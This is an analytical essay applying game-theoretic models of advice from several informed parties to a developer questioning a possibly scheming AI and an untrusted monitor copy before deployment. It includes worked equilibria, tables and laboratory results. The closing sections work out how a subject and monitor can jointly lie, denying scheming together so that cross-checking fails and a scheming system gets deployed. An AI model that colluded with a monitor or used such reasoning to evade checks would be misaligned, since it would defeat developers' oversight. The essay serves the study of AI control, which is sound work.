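# Multiple AI witnesses and collusion in multi-sender evidence games

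## The question, and what a single biased witness can tell

Sender–receiver games are economists' models of advice, in which one party knows something, another has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different things. Feddersen and Gradwohl mention in *Decentralized Advice* that political scientists have applied these games to subjects such as lobbying, campaign rhetoric and committees that advise a legislature. The versions with several informed parties address an old hope that someone who can trust no single adviser may still learn the truth by comparing several advisers' reports. AI developers have reason to share that hope, because some of the best-placed informants about an AI system are other AI systems or the system itself.

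Suppose a developer must decide whether to deploy a new system, called the subject. The developer worries that the subject is scheming, meaning that it behaves well under observation in order to pursue a hidden goal later. Before questioning anyone, the developer puts the probability of scheming at 20%, and it will deploy only if that probability falls below 5%. It can question two witnesses, the subject itself and a monitor that has read the subject's work. The monitor runs on the same weights as the subject (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) but with a different prompt. It is untrusted because nobody has ruled out that it is scheming too.

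To lower the probability that the subject is scheming from 20% to below 5%, the developer must move the odds from 1 to 4 to below 1 to 19. What it hears must therefore be more than 4.75 times as probable if the subject is harmless as if it is scheming. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. Two witnesses with opposite stakes might provide evidence that strong, because each is eager to catch the other out. But a subject and its copy may have the same stake. Does cross-checking still work if the witnesses want the same thing?

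### The terms of the game

The state is the fact that the witnesses know and the developer does not, in this case whether the subject is scheming. A witness (the "sender" in the literature) observes the state and makes a report. The developer (the "receiver") hears the report and acts. A witness's bias is the gap between the action it wants and the action best for the developer. The action a witness "wants" is the one that ranks highest by whatever goal actually shapes its reports. This definition does not require any view about machine minds.

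The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) distinguish two kinds of reports by what the witness can send in each state. In cheap talk, the witness can send any report in any state, and sending it has no direct effect on the witness's payoff. A scheming subject can type "I am not scheming" as easily as a harmless one can. With checkable evidence, the witness can produce a document only if what it shows is true, but may choose to withhold it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into these two families. This section covers only cheap talk.

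An equilibrium consists of a reporting rule for each witness, an action rule for the developer, and a belief the developer holds after each possible report. Each witness's rule must be its best choice given what everyone else does, the developer's action must be best given its belief, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. So no one gains by changing only their own behaviour, but when there are two witnesses, both might still gain by changing together.

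Bayes' rule does not apply after every combination of reports. Suppose that both witnesses in the example always report the truth. Then they never disagree, and computing the probability of scheming after a disagreement would mean dividing zero by zero. The definition therefore allows the developer to hold any belief after a disagreement, from certainty that the subject is scheming to certainty that it is harmless. The standard definition for games with several senders, which Lu (2018) uses in *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, likewise applies Bayes' rule only after combinations of reports that actually occur.

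This freedom matters because a witness deciding whether to lie has to consider what the developer would do after the lie. If the lie would produce a combination of reports that should never occur, the free belief determines the developer's response. With a single witness, the freedom makes little difference. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, shows that the developer can read any unused message as if it were one of the messages in use, and nothing changes. With two witnesses, the constructions that reveal the whole truth depend on this freedom, and Lu notes that the equilibria of such games can range from full revelation, where the developer learns the state in every case, to no communication.

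### One witness with a small bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the game with one witness, which is the benchmark for everything later. A yes-or-no state is too coarse to show the paper's result, so for now let the state be the amount of access it would be right to give the system, from 0 (none) to 1 (unrestricted), with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer's action is the amount of access it grants, and its loss is the square of the gap between the action and the state. The witness wants the system to have 0.1 more access than is right, so its loss is the square of the gap between the action and that higher amount.

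Exact reporting cannot survive even this modest disagreement. If the developer believed exact figures, a witness who knew the right level to be 0.5 would report 0.6 and get precisely what it wants. If the developer learned to subtract 0.1, the witness would add 0.2. What does survive is vagueness. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the witness in effect divides the line into intervals and reports only which interval the state lies in. (Their original proof of existence contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

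With a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The number 0.3 comes from the position of the witness who sits exactly on the line. Call the cut-off t. On hearing "below t" the developer grants the average of the states it might be facing, t/2, and on hearing "above t" it grants (1 + t)/2. A witness at t itself must be indifferent between the two, or else witnesses just to one side of the line would switch messages. Since its loss depends only on distance, indifference means that the action it wants, t + 0.1, lies halfway between the two on offer:

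t + 0.1 = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = ¼ + t/2, and so t = 0.3.

The developer then grants 0.15 or 0.65. The witness at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. A witness at 0.2 wants 0.3, so it prefers 0.15. A witness at 0.35 wants 0.45, so it prefers 0.65, though the developer would prefer 0.15 to 0.65 if it could see the state.

The report that runs against the witness's bias, "below 0.3", is the more informative of the two. It narrows the state to less than a third of the line, while "above 0.3" leaves more than two thirds of it open.

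On average the developer loses about 0.031. With no information it would grant 0.5 every time and lose 1/12, about 0.083, and if it learned the state exactly it would lose nothing. So a witness known to be biased, whose claims nobody can check, still removes a little over 60% of the loss from having no information. The vagueness also hurts the witness. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the witness's expected loss is always the developer's plus the square of the bias, which is 0.041 here and would be 0.01 under full revelation. The witness would therefore like to commit in advance to telling the whole truth, but it has no way to do so, and once it knows the state it prefers to shade its report.

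A third message is impossible because the same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three such intervals would have a total length of at least 1.2, but the line is only 1 long. In general, the largest possible number of messages, N, is the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, where b is the bias. Most of the table's rows come from Hasani Balyani and colleagues; the rows for biases of 0.10 and 0.25 follow from the same formulas.

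| Witness's bias | Messages in the best equilibrium | Cut-offs | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

In the last row, the report has no connection with the state and the developer ignores it, which economists call babbling. Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, because a witness has no reason to be informative if the developer ignores it, and the developer has no reason to heed an uninformative report. Wolitzky presents a criterion, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, that favors the two-message equilibrium at a bias of 0.1. It requires that the witness in the lowest state not wish it could prove its state. That witness wants access of 0.1, and proof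 would bring it 0. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would prefer to prove its state. With two messages it gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it would not.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that a wide communication channel does not produce fine-grained communication between learning agents with partly conflicting rewards, because their misalignment determines how detailed the communication can be. On this account, letting a subject write forty pages about itself instead of a single word would not make it a better witness.

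Long interviews help a little. In Krishna and Morgan's construction, which Wolitzky works through for this same bias of 0.1, the witness first reports whether the state is above 0.2. Then, with probability 5/9, a lottery that neither side can rig allows it to report whether the state is above 0.4. The risk of being left with the vaguer message gives the witness a reason to answer the first question honestly. The developer's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and with a bias this small, even a trusted go-between who garbles the messages could not lower it further.

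The developer gains more if it can make a binding promise to let the witness pick any level of access up to 0.9. Its loss is then only about 0.009. Without a binding promise, a developer that sees the witness pick 0.6 would know that the right level is 0.5 and want to grant that instead. In cheap talk, neither side can bind itself to such promises.

All of this depends on the state being finely graded. If only the levels 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ were possible, a witness with a bias of 0.1 would tell the truth, because the smallest available lie would put the action 0.15 above what the witness wants, while honesty leaves it only 0.1 below. Small biases therefore do no harm when even the smallest possible lie is large. This is somewhat reassuring for yes-or-no questions, provided the bias is small.

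Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models behave like Crawford and Sobel's witness. They gave eight models a state, a bias and the payoff rule, and logged 39,569 reports. The models typically reported the state plus their bias instead of an interval, so a reader who knows the bias can recover the state exactly. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the experimenters told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models often produced the correct ones (Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of messages), so lack of ability does not explain why they otherwise revealed the state.

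This result offers little reassurance. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical decoder fitted to past pairs of states and messages. As the paper acknowledges, telling the truth to such a receiver also served the witness's interests best, so the experiment provides no evidence of what the models would do when vagueness served them better. A developer asking about scheming has no past cases with known answers to fit a decoder to. The developer also doesn't know the bias, which is roughly what they are trying to find out.

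### A witness who wants deployment whatever the state

In the original question, the state and the action are each yes or no. If the subject wants deployment whether or not it is scheming, its report conveys nothing that could change the decision. Feddersen and Gradwohl give the intuition that if some message could persuade the receiver to say yes, the sender would send it in the bad case too.

In the running example, suppose some report would bring the probability of scheming below 5% and so lead to deployment. The subject would then send only reports of that kind, whether or not it was scheming, and the developer's belief would always end up below 5%. But beliefs that follow Bayes' rule must average out to the prior, which is 20%, and numbers below 5% cannot average 20%. So no such report exists, and the developer never deploys based on the subject's report alone.

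Sobel states the general condition that cheap talk can be informative only if witnesses in different states want different actions. The example fails this condition. A scheming subject wants deployment for the sake of its hidden goal. A harmless subject that shares all of the developer's aims also wants deployment, because deploying it is the right decision. The harmless subject's denial is worthless as evidence despite its good motives, since the schemer would issue the same denial.

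The argument assumes that the schemer reports strategically. If honesty training made even a scheming subject confess sometimes, a denial would be some evidence that the subject is harmless. Assuming a harmless subject always denies scheming, a denial would lower the developer's probability of scheming from 20% to below 5% only if a scheming subject would confess more than about 79% of the time. Otherwise, the case for deployment has to draw on the monitor and on what the developer can learn by comparing the two reports.

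## How several witnesses can force out the truth

A developer that hears two reports on the same matter can compare them. If both witnesses normally tell the truth, a witness that considers lying must expect its report to contradict the other's. The developer may believe anything after such a disagreement, so a theorist can look for a response that leaves a lone liar no better off than if it had told the truth. If every possible disagreement has such a response, full revelation is an equilibrium.

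### Two witnesses who both want more

Suppose again that the right amount of access to give the system is a number from 0 to 1. The subject wants 0.1 more than is right, and the monitor wants 0.3 more. Each reports a figure without seeing the other's, and the developer grants the lower of the two.

If the right level is 0.5 and the monitor reports 0.5, the subject cannot gain by reporting 0.6, because the developer grants the lower figure, which is still 0.5. Reporting 0.4 would reduce the grant to 0.4, further from the subject's preferred level of 0.6. The same reasoning applies to the monitor, despite its larger bias. When the reports differ, the developer believes the lower figure, so it has no reason to grant any other level.

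Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit this lower-report rule to the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. The rule works because the witnesses want the same kind of thing, so one response (less access) is bad for both. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that full revelation is possible when the two biases point in the same direction, for any range of states and any size of bias.

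The rule also has a yes-or-no version that applies to the deployment decision. The subject and the monitor both want deployment whether or not the subject is scheming, and the developer deploys only if both deny that the subject is scheming. If the subject is harmless, both say so, because a false confession would block the deployment they want. If the subject is scheming, both confess, and neither can gain by switching to a denial because the other's confession would still block deployment. Two denials therefore lower the probability of scheming from 20% to zero, although a denial from either witness questioned alone would have been worthless.

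But a scheming subject has no positive reason to tell the truth in this equilibrium. It confesses only because it expects the monitor to confess too, which makes its own answer irrelevant.

### Two witnesses who want opposite things

If the subject wants b more access than is right and an overcautious monitor wants b less, the lower-report rule fails, because the monitor could get exactly what it wants by reporting a figure b too low. The developer then needs a different response to disagreement.

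Say that the subject reports s and the monitor reports m. If only one of them has lied, either the right level is m and the subject lied, or the right level is s and the monitor lied. The developer cannot tell which, so its action, a, must make both lies unprofitable. In the first case the subject wants m + b, and honesty would have brought it m, which is b away. The lie gains it nothing if the action is also at least b away from m + b. The same reasoning applies to the monitor, which in the second case wants s − b. The two conditions are:

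no gain for the subject: a ≤ m or a ≥ m + 2b

no gain for the monitor: a ≥ s or a ≤ s − 2b

If the subject's figure is the lower one, any action between the two figures will do. The hard case is the natural one, in which the subject's figure is the higher. The best candidates for a punishment are then the extremes. Granting no access satisfies both conditions if s is at least 2b, and granting full access satisfies both if m is at most 1 − 2b. Both extremes fail only if m and s both lie above 1 − 2b and below 2b, and there is room for such a pair only if b is greater than ¼. (An action between the figures can also punish both witnesses, but only if the figures are at least 4b apart, which is impossible in that range.)

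On a line of length 1, with opposed biases of equal size b, full revelation is possible if and only if b is at most ¼. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) proves that on a line from −W to W, full revelation is possible exactly when the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than W. A line of length 1 has W = ½, so the condition becomes b + b ≤ ½, which gives the same limit.

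If the bias is 0.1, the developer can grant no access whenever the subject's figure is higher than the monitor's and is at least 0.2. For example, if the right level is 0.5 and the subject reports 0.6, the developer grants 0. The developer also grants 0 if the right level is 0.6 and the monitor reports 0.5, the level it wanted. If the subject's figure is higher than the monitor's but below 0.2, granting no access might suit the monitor, so the developer grants full access instead, which is far more than either witness wants.

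With a bias of 0.3, some disagreements have no such remedy. Suppose the subject reports 0.55 and the monitor reports 0.45. If the right level is 0.45, the subject wants 0.75 and gains from any action above 0.45. If the right level is 0.55, the monitor wants 0.25 and gains from any action below 0.55. Every action between 0 and 1 is above 0.45 or below 0.55, so it gives at least one of them a reason to lie. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when full revelation fails, there are two whole regions of states, and in any equilibrium the developer's action is wrong by at least some fixed amount throughout at least one of them.

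The problem is worse when the decision is yes-or-no. Suppose the subject always wants deployment and the monitor never does. The developer's rule attaches a probability of deployment to each pair of answers, and the subject tries to raise it while the monitor tries to lower it. They play the same contest whether or not the subject is scheming. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium of this contest gives the same probability of deployment, so deployment must be equally likely in both states. The probability of scheming among the cases in which the developer deploys would then still be 20%. Since the developer deploys only when that probability is below 5%, it never deploys. Opposed witnesses therefore don't expose each other through cheap talk about a yes-or-no question, whereas two witnesses with the same stake could, in equilibrium, reveal everything.

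### Three or more witnesses

With a third witness, the developer no longer needs to find a punishment. It can ignore a lone dissenter and follow the figure that all the others report. If one of three witnesses lies, the other two reports still match, so the lie doesn't change the action. This rule works for yes-or-no questions too, and for biases of any size, whether the witnesses all want more access or are biased in different directions. In the running example, the developer could question a second copy of the subject as the third witness.

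The belief behind the rule is also easier to accept than the belief behind the punishing action. A developer that hears 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 only has to believe that the witness reporting 0.6 is wrong. With two opposed witnesses, a developer that hears 0.5 and 0.6 has to conclude that the right level is 0, which neither witness reported.

The incentive to tell the truth, though, is as weak as it can be. Each witness would be just as content to report any other figure, because its report makes no difference.

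### Two questions at once

Battaglini's main contribution is a construction that gives witnesses a positive reason to be truthful. It requires the developer to decide at least two things at once. Suppose these are the right amounts of computing power and network access, both measured on open-ended scales. The subject prefers one unit more computing power than is right and exactly the right amount of network access, so its bias is (1, 0). The monitor prefers the right amount of computing power and one unit more network access than is right, so its bias is (0, 1).

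The developer asks each witness only about the matter on which it has no bias, taking the figure for computing power from the monitor and the figure for network access from the subject. If the right combination is (3, 5), the subject's ideal is (4, 5). The monitor's truthful report sets the first number at 3, so the subject can change only the second. If the subject reports 5, the result is (3, 5) and its loss is 1, the square of the distance from (4, 5). If it reports 6, the result is (3, 6) and its loss is 2. The subject therefore does best by telling the truth, and the same holds for the monitor.

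The witnesses cannot disagree, because they answer different questions. Every pair of answers describes a possible state, so the developer does not need a belief about what impossible pairs would mean. The size of the biases does not matter either. Even if the subject wanted a thousand extra units of computing power, it would still want the right amount of network access.

The biases need not be at right angles. Suppose the monitor's bias is (1, 1), so that both witnesses now want too much computing power. The developer can ask the monitor for the right amount of computing power and the subject for the right total of the two resources, then subtract to find the right amount of network access. The true total is 8. If the subject overstates it as 9, the result is (3, 6), which the subject likes less than (3, 5), as before. If the monitor overstates computing power as 4, the fixed total forces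 network access down to 4. The monitor wanted (4, 6), so its loss is 4, compared with 2 if it tells the truth.

In general, the developer chooses the questions so that each witness can move the action only at right angles to its own bias. Along that line, the witness's favourite point is also the best one for the developer. This is possible unless the two biases lie on a single line. For example, if the subject's bias is (1, 0) and the monitor's is (2, 0), both are trustworthy only about network access. Two copies with the same bias would have the same problem, and the developer would have to fall back on the lower-report rule for computing power.

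The published version, Battaglini (2002), concludes that when there is more than one dimension, full revelation is possible for all but exceptional combinations of biases, however large the conflict of interest. The 1999 draft adds that a witness need not fully know the other's preferences, but the direction of each bias must be common knowledge because the developer uses those directions to choose the questions.

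### When witnesses make mistakes

Battaglini does not consider the one-dimensional equilibria plausible, and the draft proposes a test for them. In the test, each witness has a tiny probability of seeing a random state instead of the true one, without knowing it. Any pair of reports can then occur, so the developer's beliefs after every disagreement must follow Bayes' rule and can no longer be chosen freely.

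If the witnesses are truthful, all levels of access are equally likely, and one observation in a thousand is wrong, then a developer that hears 0.5 and 0.7 will infer that one witness has made a mistake. It can't tell which, so it grants about 0.6. But then a witness with a bias of 0.1 can get what it wants by reporting a figure 0.2 too high. Battaglini proves that no truthful equilibrium in one dimension passes this test, whatever the biases. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind passes it.

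Even if the developer can bind itself to the lower-report rule, the possibility of monitor errors makes a subject that was indifferent between truth and exaggeration prefer to exaggerate. A subject that sees 0.5 loses nothing by reporting 0.6 when the monitor is accurate, and it gains when the monitor's figure is too high.

The yes-or-no version fails for the same reason. A scheming subject loses nothing by denying if the monitor confesses, and its denial secures deployment if the monitor has mistakenly concluded that the subject is harmless. Any chance of such a mistake therefore makes denial strictly better than confession. Majority voting among three witnesses that all want deployment does not help, because a denial then matters whenever one of the other two has made that mistake. By contrast, Battaglini shows that the two-question construction still works with small errors, because each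 witness strictly prefers to tell the truth and no pair of answers is unexpected.

On a line, equilibria can still come arbitrarily close to full revelation and survive a small probability of random observations. Meyer and colleagues cite two 2014 papers that construct such equilibria, one by Ambrus and Lu and the other by Rubanov.

Honest witnesses also commonly make small mistakes, such as reporting 0.50 and 0.51 after reading the same evidence. A sensible rule should respond to a small discrepancy with a small adjustment. The lower-report rule does this by granting 0.50, but the punishing action for opposed witnesses requires a much larger adjustment. If the subject's report is slightly higher than the other witness's, the conditions derived above require an action about 2b or more away from both reports. With a bias of 0.1, the developer must therefore shift access by about 0.2 over a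 difference of 0.01. Ambrus and Takahashi find a similar problem in two dimensions. If the set of possible states has a smooth boundary and the biases do not point in the same direction, no fully revealing equilibrium makes only small adjustments for small discrepancies, however small the biases are.

### Limited options and unknown biases

Battaglini's construction assumes that no combination of answers is out of range. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the problem with a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education. Suppose the right shares are 60% for education, 30% for the military and 10% for healthcare.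 If the left-wing analyst truthfully reports 30% for the military but the right-wing analyst reports 80% for education, the answers add up to 110%. The policymaker still has to choose a budget, and an analyst may prefer that budget to the one that truthful answers would have produced.

For a bounded set of options, Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation remains possible under arbitrarily large biases only if one option is the worst, or tied for the worst, for both witnesses. In the budget example, that option is spending everything on healthcare. For two witnesses who both want more access, it is granting none. Opposed witnesses on a line have no such option, so they stop being fully informative once their biases are large.

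The construction still works if computing power and network access each have their own ceiling, because any permitted figure for one can be combined with any permitted figure for the other. Problems arise when a limit links the two, as a shared budget does.

A developer worried about scheming faces a more serious difficulty, because it does not know the witnesses' biases. Meyer and colleagues study a developer that knows only a range of directions for each witness's bias and knows no upper limit on the bias's size. Its response to a disagreement must then deter lies for every bias the witnesses might have. They prove that full revelation is possible here if and only if it would be possible for each pair of directions taken separately. When it is possible, the developer can achieve it with what they call the min rule, which generalises the lower-report rule and gives small punishments for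 small discrepancies.

On the scale from 0 to 1, the lower-report rule works under fairly weak assumptions. The developer need not know how much extra access each witness wants, or whether a witness is biased at all, because an unbiased witness also does best by reporting the truth. But the developer must be able to rule out that either witness wants less access than is right. If the monitor might be strongly overcautious, the two witnesses might have opposing biases, and full revelation is impossible.

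### Many witnesses who each know a little

In all the constructions so far, every witness knows the state, or very nearly. A developer might instead question many instances that have each seen weak evidence of whether the subject is scheming, and hope that their errors cancel out. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) analyses this situation for witnesses who all want the same thing. Each witness receives a noisy signal and votes for or against a proposal, and the decision-maker sees the tally but is not bound by it. Earlier work had found that the tally of a large enough group reveals the truth if the witnesses and the decision-maker would agree once they knew the state, and if their thresholds for acting under uncertainty are not too far apart.

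Chen adds a state in which the developer and the witnesses would disagree. Suppose the proposal is to hold the system back. In one state the system is so dangerous that even the witnesses want it held back, and in another it is harmless and everyone wants it deployed. In the state between them, only the witnesses want it deployed. A witness's vote matters only if the tally is right at the point where the developer changes its mind. With many informative votes, that point lies between the harmless state and the disputed one, since the developer wants to hold the system back in both of the more dangerous states. A witness can therefore reason that if its vote matters, the state is one of the two in which it wants deployment, so it votes against holding the system back whatever its own signal was.

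As the number of witnesses grows, each vote conveys almost no information, and the developer never fully learns the state, however many witnesses it asks. When the thresholds differ by a moderate amount, even a tiny probability of the disputed state prevents any communication in a large group. Chen shows that a developer could avoid this problem if it could commit in advance to choosing at random between two voting rules. One rule turns truthful votes into the decision the developer wants, and the other creates a second situation in which a single vote matters, which restores the reason to vote truthfully.

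### Questioning witnesses in turn

The lower-report rule also depends on the witnesses reporting without seeing each other's answers. Suppose the right level of access is 0.5, both witnesses want 0.1 more than that, and the monitor sees the subject report 0.6 before giving its own answer. If the monitor reports 0.5, the developer grants 0.5. If it also reports 0.6, the developer grants 0.6, which is what the monitor wants. The monitor therefore repeats the exaggeration, and the subject, which can foresee this, has an incentive to exaggerate in the first place.

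Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, prove that when a decision-maker consults two experts in turn on a one-dimensional question, no equilibrium reveals everything. Consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions. In the latter case, an extended debate in which the experts can rebut each other may bring out the whole truth. A second witness with the same bias is therefore worth questioning only if the two answer separately, while witnesses with opposed biases can be useful even when each hears the other.

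With two questions at once, the order matters less. Battaglini's draft proves that the construction also works when the witnesses report in sequence, if their biases are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). It fails with biases of (1, 0) and (1, 1). The subject could speak first and report a total of 9 instead of 8. The monitor's best reply would then be to report 3.5 for computing power, and the developer would grant (3.5, 5.5), which both witnesses prefer to the result of telling the truth.

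### What people do in the laboratory

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's construction on 249 students in New York. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles marked in degrees, which made 129,600 equally likely combinations. Circles have no edges, so no pair of recommendations could point outside the range of possible states. Two players saw the state, and each recommended a point on each circle. A third player saw the recommendations, knew both biases and chose the final points. Each player earned $20 if the choice matched that player's ideal and $8 less for every 45 degrees of distance from it, down to a minimum of $5.

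In every treatment, each sender had a bias of about 60 degrees, and the two biases were at right angles. The treatments differed only in how the biases were oriented. In the simplest treatment, each sender had no bias on one of the circles, so the receiver only had to take each point from the sender with no bias on that circle. In the others, the experimenters rotated the biases so the receiver had to combine information from both circles to find either point. An efficiency of 0% means the receiver did no better than with no information, and 100% means full revelation.

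| Biases of the two senders, in degrees (first circle, second circle) | Efficiency in the last five rounds | Receiver's average payoff, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 60) and (60, 0) | 77% | $15.19 |
| (−30, 50) and (50, 30) | 56% | $11.12 |
| (−45, 45) and (45, 45) | 39% | $9.28 |

Receivers usually learned only part of the information. In the last five rounds of the simplest treatment, they chose the exact state in 58 of 240 cases. In the two rotated treatments together, they did so in 1 of 665 cases.

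The senders account for at most half of the loss. In all three treatments, most of them exaggerated roughly in the direction of their own bias, as one version of the fully revealing equilibrium predicts, though less precisely in the rotated treatments. The receivers could have worked out the truth from these exaggerations. Suppose that in the last treatment the state is (100, 200) and the senders recommend (60, 240) and (120, 220), which average to (90, 230). The senders' biases are opposite on the first circle, so the gap of 60 between their figures there is the sum of their exaggerations. Both exaggerate upwards on the second circle, so the average there is too high by half of that sum, or 30. The gap of 20 on the second circle is how much more the first sender exaggerated, so the average on the first circle is too low by half of that, or 10. Correcting both averages gives (100, 200).

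Vespa and Wilson found that receivers treated each circle as a separate problem, with no sign that they used such comparisons between circles. Receivers took a weighted average of the recommendations when the senders' biases were opposed, but when the biases pointed the same way, they commonly subtracted a fixed amount from the less exaggerated figure. This is close to the lower-report rule, except that these receivers expected even the lower figure to be too high, and they were usually right.

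Revelation is also harder when the range of states is limited. Vespa and Wilson cite an independent experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, who found significantly less revelation when a sender could make the combined messages point to an impossible state.

Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever controls the terms of a debate should frame the issues so that each expert is unbiased on one of them. The receiver would then not need to do the calculation. A developer could frame the issues this way for AI witnesses only if it already knew what each of them had a stake in.

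## Why a joint lie undoes the cross-check

In every construction so far, a witness deciding whether to lie assumes that the other will report honestly. Most of these constructions fail if the subject and the monitor can change their reports together.

### Two tests for a joint lie

Robert Aumann introduced the stricter of two standard tests in 1959. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players can make all its members better off by changing their actions while everyone else's stay the same. An equilibrium is collusion-proof if it passes this test for every group of witnesses, with the developer's response to each combination of reports held fixed. Lu's *Monotonic Cheap Talk* applies this definition state by state. Lu suggests that one reason to hold the response fixed is that the developer may not know the witnesses can collude.

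Moreno and Wooders (1996) describe Aumann's requirement as too strong, because it counts joint deviations that the participants themselves would break. Two witnesses might agree on a lie that benefits both, although each would do better still by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. If they can't bind themselves to the agreement, neither has much reason to expect the other to keep it.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker test than strong equilibrium for players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if it withstands every self-enforcing joint deviation. A joint deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the deviating group would gain from a further self-enforcing deviation. With two witnesses, the only smaller group is a single witness, so a joint lie is self-enforcing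 if neither witness would gain by reporting something else when they expect the other to stick to the lie.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) uses the term in a newer, different sense. It applies the term to a single sender, and the coalitions are groups of that sender's possible types.

### When both witnesses want more

Under the lower-report rule, the developer grants the lower of the two reports. Suppose the right level of access is 0.5, and the subject and the monitor each want 0.1 more. If both tell the truth, the developer grants 0.5. If both report 0.6, it grants 0.6, which is what both want. Neither gains by changing its report alone, because reporting 0.5 would lower the grant and reporting 0.7 would leave it at 0.6. The joint lie is therefore self-enforcing, so the truthful equilibrium fails both tests.

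The lie also works when the biases differ. A monitor with a bias of 0.3 would prefer a grant of 0.8, but it still gains if both report 0.6. It cannot raise the grant by reporting more than 0.6, because the subject's figure would then be the lower one. The less biased witness therefore determines how large a self-enforcing lie can be.

The witnesses do not even need an agreement to exaggerate. Suppose the truth is 0.5 and the subject wants 0.6. If the monitor reports 0.5 or less, the developer grants the monitor's figure whether the subject reports 0.5 or 0.6. If the monitor reports more than 0.5, the subject gets 0.5 by telling the truth, but by reporting 0.6 it gets the monitor's figure or 0.6, whichever is lower, and either is closer to what it wants. Overstating by the amount of its bias is therefore never worse for the subject and sometimes better.

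A small chance that the monitor was mistaken was enough to lead the subject to exaggerate. A small chance that the monitor is exaggerating has the same effect, and the monitor can reason the same way about the subject.

If a developer does not foresee the joint lie, its loss depends on what the witnesses want. If both have a bias of 0.1, the grant is 0.1 too high except near the top of the scale, and the developer's average loss is about 0.009. This is close to its loss when it promises to let a single witness pick any level up to 0.9. Colluding against the lower-report rule in effect lets the witnesses choose the level, much as such a promise would, and the developer can tolerate this when their bias is small.

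The yes-or-no version is much worse. The developer deploys only if both witnesses deny that the subject is scheming, and both witnesses want deployment whether or not it is. If the subject is scheming, both deny it, and neither would gain by confessing. A developer that trusts the rule therefore deploys every time, including the 20% of cases in which the subject is scheming. A developer that foresees the joint lie never deploys, because two denials are equally likely whether or not the subject is scheming. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and the developer needs 4.75 to deploy.

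Adding a third witness does not solve the problem. If the developer ignores a lone dissenter, any two witnesses can determine the action by agreeing on a figure. Among three biased witnesses on a single scale, at least two want the action moved in the same direction, and they can outvote the third by agreeing on the same exaggeration. If the third reports the truth, neither of the two wants to switch to the truth, because that would give the true figure a majority. Under majority rule, adding an overcautious witness to two copies of the subject therefore achieves nothing.

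### Favours across two questions

Battaglini's two-question construction holds up better. In the earlier example, the right combination of computing power and network access is (3, 5). The subject wants (4, 5) and reports on network access, while the monitor wants (3, 6) and reports on computing power. Each reports on the quantity about which the other is biased, so each can help the other by overstating its figure.

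| Reports | Result | Subject's distance from its ideal | Monitor's distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | (3, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| Both overstate by 0.5 | (3.5, 5.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Only the monitor overstates | (3.5, 5) | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Only the subject overstates | (3, 5.5) | 1.12 | 0.5 |

Both witnesses prefer the exchange of favours to the truth, so the truthful equilibrium is not strong. But the exchange is not self-enforcing. If the subject expects the monitor to overstate computing power, it can reduce its own distance from 0.71 to 0.5 by reporting network access truthfully. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best by telling the truth whatever the other reports, even though both would be better off if they both lied.

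The truthful equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof for any two biases that do not lie on a single line, provided the witnesses' losses are quadratic and the scales have no limits. Each witness can move the result only at right angles to its own bias, and along that line it prefers the point closest to the right combination. Only the right combination is closest along both lines at once, so in any joint lie at least one witness would gain by changing its report.

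The developer is protected here only because the witnesses cannot rely on each other. A binding agreement would remove that protection, and a long series of similar decisions might, since a witness that refused a favour today could lose one tomorrow. The protection would also disappear if each witness cared about the other's loss as much as its own. Both would then want (3.5, 5.5) and would overstate without any promise. They would have the same bias, (0.5, 0.5), so the developer could no longer find a separate question on which to trust each witness.

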